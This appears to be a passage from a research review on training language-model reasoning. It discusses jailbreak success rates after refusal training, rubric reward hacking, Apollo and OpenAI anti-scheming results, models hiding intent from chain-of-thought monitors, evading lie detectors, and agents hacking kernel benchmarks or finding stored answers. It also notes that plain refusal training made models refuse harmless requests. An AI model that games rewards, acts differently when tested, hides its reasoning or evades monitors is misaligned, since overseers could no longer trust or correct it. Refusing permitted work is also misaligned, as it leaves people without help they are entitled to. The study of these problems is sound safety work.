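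They then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 500 harmful requests. One version learned to refuse without giving reasons. Another used OpenAI's method, with detailed rules for each category and GPT-4o as the filter. A third learned from reasoning generated by prompting with the brief rule and cases. Their own method, CADA, uses the brief rule and cases with reinforcement learning. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded after each kind of training.

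| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Refusals without reasons | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Brief rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Cases again outperformed detailed rules, by 1 to 9 points. Plain refusals protected Deepthought far better than any kind of reasoning, but they also made the models refuse many harmless requests. With CADA, by contrast, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1% for LLaMA and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought.

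This does not show that worked cases are better than deliberative alignment, because Jin and colleagues never combined the detailed rules with reinforcement learning, which was half of OpenAI's method. Compared with the rule version, the case version also both adds cases and shortens the rules, so the shorter rules might have helped by themselves.

CADA's reward is also a weak constraint on reasoning. It gives −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without a reason, and 1 for refusing with any reasoning. Every training request is harmful, so "This is bad, so I must refuse" would earn a perfect score every time. Jin and colleagues defend this reward on the grounds that the model's reasons for refusing were generally sensible. A KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point may have helped preserve those reasons, along with the model's willingness to answer harmless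 questions. A longer training run would put more pressure on the model to give the same generic reason for every refusal.

### Citing a rule, applying it and acting on it

A model can fail to follow a written rule in several ways. Suppose the rule forbids helping anyone get into another person's account, and a user asks for help reading an ex-partner's email. The model might never mention the rule. It might cite the rule but misapply it, reasoning that the request is fine because the couple once shared a password. Or it might correctly conclude that the rule forbids the request and then explain how to get in anyway. It could also refuse out of habit, which gives the right answer without using the rule.

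Searching a rationale for a rule's name shows only whether the model cited the rule. Testing whether the model applied it correctly requires a reader who understands both the rule and the request, and testing whether the model acted on it requires looking at the answer. The filters in deliberative alignment and STAR-1 examined the reasoning before it entered the training data, but the main tests of the trained models measured behavior. OpenAI's main comparison counts refusals and compliance, while Jin and colleagues and the STAR-1 study scored only final responses. These results are good evidence of whether models act on rules, but very indirect evidence of whether they cite or apply them. OpenAI's paper states the hope of training models to be "right for the right reasons", which refusal rates can't establish.

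*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that these abilities can occur separately. For the paper, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on rules against deceptive or covert actions. The training covered a narrow set of situations in which the models had an incentive to break rules secretly. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that also included sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

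In some of the remaining cases, the models never considered the rules. In others, they discussed the rules but acted covertly anyway, and in a very few they invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. All three failures are rare. Apollo Research gives examples but doesn't report how common each one is.

Part of the improvement may also come from the models recognizing the tests. After training, o3 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 4.5% of responses, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. Further experiments on o3 showed that this kind of reasoning makes covert actions less likely. Such reasoning is too rare to explain a thirtyfold drop by itself, but a model might recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning.

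The training's effect mostly lasted when the researchers later trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. However, it began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

### Rubrics

OpenAI's rules apply to a whole category of requests. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a single question, each with a weight. For a response y, a judge decides whether each criterion k is met (sₖ = 1) or not (sₖ = 0), and the reward is

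R(y) = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Developers can also add criteria with negative weights for things a response should avoid. Process reward models score each step of a solution, whereas a rubric can score anything its author can describe, including a rationale or an answer. The studies below used rubrics to score answers.

Suppose a question concerns an elderly patient who takes blood thinners and has hit their head. The rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for explaining how blood thinners work and 2 for suggesting a follow-up appointment. An answer that does everything except advise urgent care earns 7 of 12 points (0.58), while one that only advises urgent care earns 5 (0.42). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the general weakness that a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. One way to limit this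 is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two problems. The judge may credit a response for criteria it doesn't meet, and the rubric may leave out something important. To study the first, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models checked the judges' decisions but had no influence on training.

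Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They defined the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. Testing a judge on ordinary responses therefore gives little idea of how often it will be wrong about the points a model gains by training against it.

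A rising exploitation rate could partly be an artifact, because as real progress slows, the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of new credits even if the model isn't exploiting them. But scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also suggest that quality suffered. Under the weak judge, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Under the strong judge, it kept improving to 0.316.

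Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a broad match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Because a better judge still makes the same kinds of mistakes, there is a case for writing criteria that each ask for one explicit claim.

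Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to detect hacking without a panel, using the same trick as deliberative alignment. They put the rubric C in the model's prompt and sample responses o. They then measure how much less likely the model would be to write those responses without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log π(o|x) − log π(o|x, C)] per token

As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, Δ rises toward zero. Across four training runs, its correlation with the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and level off will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the weak judge's score was still at or near its maximum when training ended.

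A stronger judge did not fix the second problem. After training with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric rated the trained model's responses higher, but judges that rated overall quality without a rubric rated the original model's higher. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria gave credit for including particular content, so adding claims raised the score. The evidence that this caused the decline is correlational.

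Others have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can identify when the model begins to exploit those biases. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing defective rubrics before training starts.

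### Attacking the rubric first

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, an October study, build such repairs into a self-training loop. A language model writes both the practice questions and their rubrics, so no person approves the rules. People supply a general description of the target task, and the model draws on a library of medical references. The loop then works as follows:

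1. An adversary sees the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both. If the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, the rubric passes.
4. If it doesn't, the model proposes new criteria. It keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer alone meets it, and a negative one only if the exploit alone does. It then rewrites the question and rubric, and the adversary attacks again. This happens at most twice.
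5. A second model, the solver, trains on the questions with GRPO. The exploits also guide changes to the instructions for writing future questions and rubrics.

One question was about preventing stroke in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric gave high marks to answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced drug dose without justification. After the repair added criteria for both errors, the solver's average reward on the question fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

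The researchers tested the solvers on HealthBench Professional, whose questions and rubrics come from physicians. A nine-billion-parameter solver scored 0.424 after training on rubrics generated from fixed instructions. Improving the questions and instructions during training, with no adversary, raised the score to 0.506, and adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. The adversary therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total 10.9-point gain. A 27-billion-parameter solver gained 12.4 points. Without a stronger outside model to write and judge, the smaller solver still gained 10.3 points with access to medical references, but only 4.0 without them.

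The gains also carried over to difficult finance and law questions, where the larger solver scored 6.6 points above the untrained model, compared with 1.2 points after training on unrepaired rubrics. The solver is therefore less likely to have learned only the habits of one medical judge. However, these tests also use rubrics, so they could share some of the blind spots that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

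Repairing the rubrics weakened the exploits but did not eliminate them. Across the rubrics that the loop rewrote, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. But after the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The loop trains on a question even if the adversary can still beat its rubric.

Dai and colleagues also collected 12,147 cases from training in which the solver's top-scoring answer on the rubric lost to a lower-scoring one when a judge compared them without the rubric. In a third of these cases, the top-scoring answer contained false or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. In one business report, the solver treated an entire market as the firm's own revenue. Loosely worded criteria, such as "mentions in some way", accounted for 29% of cases, and missing requirements for useful content for 1% or less.

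Based on these figures, rubrics seem to need more penalties for errors, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that answers became fuller and less accurate. Yet about four-fifths of the criteria that the repair step accepted rewarded content instead of penalizing errors. That may be one reason why unpenalized errors remained the most common exploit.

In another 14% of cases, the rubric was wrong, out of date or too rigid, and a correct answer lost points. On science and business reports, the figure was 32%. Attacking a rubric doesn't reliably expose these mistakes, because the model that attacks the rubric also writes the honest answer, which may contain the same error. An expert reading the rubric could catch the mistake, but the method is designed for fields where expert time is scarce.

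## Which checks to train on and which to keep for evaluation

A supervisor might have several checks on a model's reasoning, such as a step checker, a rubric judge and a monitor that looks for signs of cheating. Training on a check pushes the model to score better on it, so a check has to be kept out of training to remain independent evidence. For example, a second process reward model gave near-zero scores to solutions tailored to the first. Researchers disagree about which checks to train on and which to hold out, most sharply when the checks read the model's reasoning.

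### Whether reasoning is a special case

The argument for training on reasoning starts from the premise that every training signal is a proxy. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, points out that developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behavior. By convention, they may apply these measures to a model's outputs but not to its chain of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for such a rule and thinks experiments should settle the matter. Training on reasoning could have a large payoff, because some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons, are hard to specify through outputs alone.

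John Wentworth accepts that outputs and reasoning are alike in this respect but draws the opposite conclusion. His *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) compares training on human feedback to paying programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors and stop reporting the rest, so the software fails silently. On this view, developers should train on fewer proxies, since people can't fix problems they don't see.

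The best reply came from a commenter on Wentworth's essay, who objected that feedback partly fixes problems and partly hides them. If so, whether it helps depends on the proportions. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, so safety researchers add little by working on feedback methods. That may be true, but it concerns how researchers should spend their time and doesn't establish how much feedback fixes compared with how much it hides.

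### What training against a detector selects for

The main danger, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Nanda's side doesn't deny this. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) gives direct evidence for it, reporting that penalizing bad intent in models' reasoning led them to hide it, while most of the misbehavior continued. OpenAI recommends against strong pressure on the reasoning of its most capable class of models. It found that light pressure can help, but warns that developers would struggle to tell when the hiding begins.

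Nanda counters that training usually takes the easiest route to a higher reward, so a check doesn't have to be unbeatable if honest work is easier than evasion.

An invented example shows when this works. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, minus 0.5 if a check catches it. If the check catches hacks with probability d, a hack earns 1 − 0.5d on average, or 0.6 when d is 80%. If an honest solution earns 0.9, hacking earns more only when d is below 20%, so the model would have to become much better at hiding before it gained anything. But if the problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, an honest attempt earns 0. Hacking then earns more whatever d is, and every improvement in hiding raises the reward further. The same check could therefore encourage honesty on easy problems and concealment on hard ones.

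The LessWrong essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), which tentatively favors more training on proxies, cites a study with a similar message, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. Kaufmann and colleagues separated the part of the reward that depends on outputs from the part that depends on reasoning, and found that reasoning became harder to monitor when the two conflicted. In the bus problem, a penalty for admitting to a guess conflicts with a reward for reaching 45 if the model gets there by guessing. A reward for correct arithmetic doesn't conflict with it, because a sound rationale earns both rewards.

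The essay also collects evidence that strong or varied checks are safer to train on. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put subtle flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past a monitor that read only the code, or one that read both the reasoning and the code. When it had to get past both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped. FAR, a safety research group, trained models against a lie detector that read their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, models lied less than 25% of the time.

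These results are encouraging but hard to apply. FAR could measure its detector's accuracy because it knew which statements were lies. In ordinary training, nobody knows what share of misbehavior a check misses, and that share can grow as the model learns. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, for example, was wrong far more often about the points the model gained in training than about its original answers. Anthropic's result also depends on the model's capabilities. Sonnet 3.7 is well behind current models, and a stronger model might satisfy both monitors dishonestly.

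### What a held-out check is worth

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train on a model's reasoning. Mowshowitz distinguishes the model's final output, the method that produced it, and the tool that people use to inspect the method. Developers should train only on the output, because they need the tool to detect misbehavior. A model that has learned to pass the tool's checks will pass them whether or not it behaves well.

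Mowshowitz applies this to indirect pressure too. If developers use a monitor to find and close loopholes in their training tasks, the remaining loopholes are the ones the monitor misses, and further training would favor those. The warning is fair, but it implies that any use of a check makes it slightly less reliable. A rule against all such use would leave developers unable to act on the monitor's findings.

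Bronson Schoen offered a more precise version in reply to Nanda. Someone who trains on behavior can check the reasoning behind it to see whether an improvement is real, and someone who trains on the reasoning can still check the model's internal activity, but after training on the internals there is nothing further back to check. This is the strongest answer to the charge that critics single out reasoning arbitrarily, because it gives a reason to treat the stages differently. Schoen also worries that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes hiding, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

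Nanda replied that "held-out detector" covers many tools. A common one is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property such as deception from a model's internal activity. If training breaks one kind of probe, another may still work. Nanda guesses that developers who train against a fixed probe could still train a new one on the finished model. Retraining the probe every 100 steps worries Nanda more, because it would push the model to become unreadable to probes in general. One commenter expected reinforcement learning to defeat new probes even if the original stayed fixed. Nobody in the exchange had data on this, which supports Nanda's main point that researchers should run the experiments. Nanda also doubts that interpretability tools are reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, so training on them may lose less than the critics assume.

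The most important consideration in choosing checks is whether their mistakes overlap. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some proxies and reserving others whose failures are as unrelated as possible. A second language model that shares the training judge's weakness for long answers would be a poor held-out check, because padding could raise both models' scores. A program that recomputes the arithmetic would provide better evidence, because padding doesn't affect it. Deliberative alignment partly applies this division, since its judge doesn't see the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

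### Rejecting a finished model

Developers can also use a check to decide whether to keep a model, without using the check in any training update. They can apply it once after training and, if the model fails, discard it. This puts much less optimization pressure on the check than training on it does.

The following thought experiment, adapted from the essay to apply to rationales, shows why. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training recipes, of which 100 produce models that reason soundly and 900 produce models that write sham rationales. A test passes 90% of the sound models and 10% of the sham ones. Suppose also that a small change to a sham model is enough to make it pass.

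| Use of the test | Sound models that pass | Sham models that pass | Share of passing models that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on finished models | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| In every update | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Applying the test once raises the chance of getting a sound model from 10% to 50%. If every update rewards passing, the sham models also make the small change needed to pass, so passing no longer distinguishes them from sound models.

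We can measure the difference in pressure in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Of the 1,000 finished models, 180 pass, so accepting only those applies log₂(1000/180), or about 2.5 bits of selection. That isn't enough to find a rare trick. If training picks the best of eight attempts at each update, it can apply up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per update, or 3,000 bits over 1,000 updates. STaR's filter is like the second case because, although it only accepts or rejects rationales, the model trains on the accepted ones and then writes more.

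The advantage of testing only at the end depends on the assumptions. This approach costs more money because the developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. The recipes may also share a flaw. If only 1% of them work and sound models are just twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound.

Training on the test could be the better choice if it makes more models sound. If it raised the share of sound models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would still be better off than with the 50% from testing only at the end. The developer couldn't learn this from the test, because every model would now pass it, and this is the best argument for having more than one check.

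A developer who uses each evaluation failure to design the next training recipe is also training on the test, but more slowly. Self-improving agents do this automatically and over many more rounds.

### Separate signals in a self-improving agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a system that uses one score to guide an agent's work and a separate one to decide whether to keep the agent. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to improve a score it can see, such as a trained model's accuracy on public data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better on private data that the research agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so none can do better just by using more resources. The language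 models stay fixed, and only the code that controls how they search, what they remember and how they check their work changes.

In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and seven raised the private grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a type of task that had not been used in the selection. Each agent had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and could see only how fast each one ran in isolation. The researchers put the finished kernels into real training programs, testing 38 combinations of kernel and program, to see how much of the speedup remained.

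| Agent | Share of combinations with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| After 47 steps | 39% |
| After 85 steps (final) | 32% |
| Built by people | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is a fall from 21 of 38 combinations to 12. That is substantial given that nobody selected for it, but the sample is small and the figures come from one lineage. The final agent beats the human-built one by only three combinations, too few to conclude that it hacks less.

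Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the decline in hacking, and they don't compare AIDE² with a version that selects on the visible score. Separating the signals may have helped, since rewrites that exploit the visible score shouldn't raise a private one. But one rewrite reminded the agent in every coding prompt that its solution would face private data, which might have reduced hacking by itself. Another penalized suspiciously high scores, though it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on their held-out runs.

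The separation also wasn't complete. One task's private scoring program failed every test case whenever a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The patch may be a sign of good behavior, as Srikanth and colleagues present it, but it also means that a rewrite could change how a private score was calculated, and a less helpful patch could have exploited that. The outer agent also sees the private grades of earlier versions when it proposes the next one, so the private grade is held out from the inner agent but is the outer loop's training signal. The kernel tasks are better evidence because neither loop used them.

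### Fixed rules that can overrule the judge

Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a language-model judge's verdicts should inform decisions in a self-improvement loop but never settle them. The argument draws on months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts and legal compliance.

In an early version, one model rated the quality of codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The average error started at 0.96 points. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the first model returned prose with no ratings in it. The software found no rating to read, so it recorded a 3 for every codebase. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the first model's real scores, the error fell to 0.92 and the system adopted the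 placeholder.

Wahi's current design, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no part can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a small edit to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the text of the edit. Only a fourth component can run tests and change files. If p is the proposed edit and S the current prompt, the system applies the edit only when

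M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

where M is 1 if the edit passes all the mechanical checks and T is 1 if the Teacher approves. It then measures the share R of training cases that the new prompt passes, and keeps the edit only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The method still uses the Teacher because fixed rules can't distinguish instructions that state a general principle from those that memorize a test case.

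The system also has checks that this rule doesn't cover. It sets some cases aside permanently and raises a warning if the training score improves while the score on those cases doesn't. It also includes *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Wahi had good reason to add these, because agents in one earlier evaluation found stored copies of the answers and scored 100%, when their true pass rate was 68%.

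Separating proposal from approval is sensible, but the case for fixed rules is weaker than it looks. The software that recorded a 3 for every unreadable answer was following a fixed rule, and that rule made the empty instructions look good. Persuasion can't change the result of a fixed rule, but the rule can still be wrong, and an optimizer can find the cases its author didn't foresee. Treating unreadable answers as failures would have stopped this exploit, and the same remedy works for steps a checker can't read.

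Wahi acknowledges the remaining weaknesses. When the Teacher rejects an edit, the model that drafted it sees the objections and can try again up to three times, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher instead of improving the prompt. The test sets contain between 9 and 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. In the codebase example, people scored only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated to their scores produced the rest of the "human" ratings. The report is useful as a catalog of failures that occurred in practice, but it doesn't measure how much each safeguard helps.

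### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that better rules can't close these gaps in general. They treat an agent as a computer program p and an update as another program q. A gate V takes both as input and must always stop with a decision to accept or reject the update. The true score J measures how good a program is. A gate is *sound* if every update it accepts raises J, and *complete* if it accepts every update that raises J.

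No gate can be both. To see why, let a program score 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and let the current program p output 0. Now consider an update q that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

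A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the gate only needs to find one improvement in a list of proposals, or if it makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome update harder to write, but the update still exists.

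The result is less discouraging than it may sound. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate can also accept only updates proven to be improvements, which is safe but means rejecting infinitely many good updates. The theorem doesn't cover human review, because a person isn't a program that always halts. No one has shown that trained language models produce anything like q. Moser and colleagues note that the part about judging single updates is close to a restatement of a theorem from 1953.

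The guarantees return if the gate runs each program for at most T steps and considers at most B proposals, each produced within a time limit. The gate can then test every proposal and pick one that raises the score within T steps, if one exists. The trick with q then fails because q would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q times out and scores 0.

But this gate is sound only for the time-limited score, which is a proxy. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the time-limited score and lower the true score. With ten tasks, for example, each update could make the agent faster on one task but cause it to give up on another.

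| Updates accepted | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, but the agent can solve only half of what it could before. None of these updates deceives the gate or refers to it. This result is more relevant to self-training because evaluations ordinarily limit time or length. Zhang's tests of Verified Self-Improvement, for example, cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens.

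A longer time limit would reveal the loss immediately. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the short limit for routine updates and occasionally retesting with a longer one. The longer test then acts as a held-out check, and like any such check, it becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the system proposing updates can learn when the long tests happen, it can adapt to them, and nobody yet knows how fast the true score could then fall.
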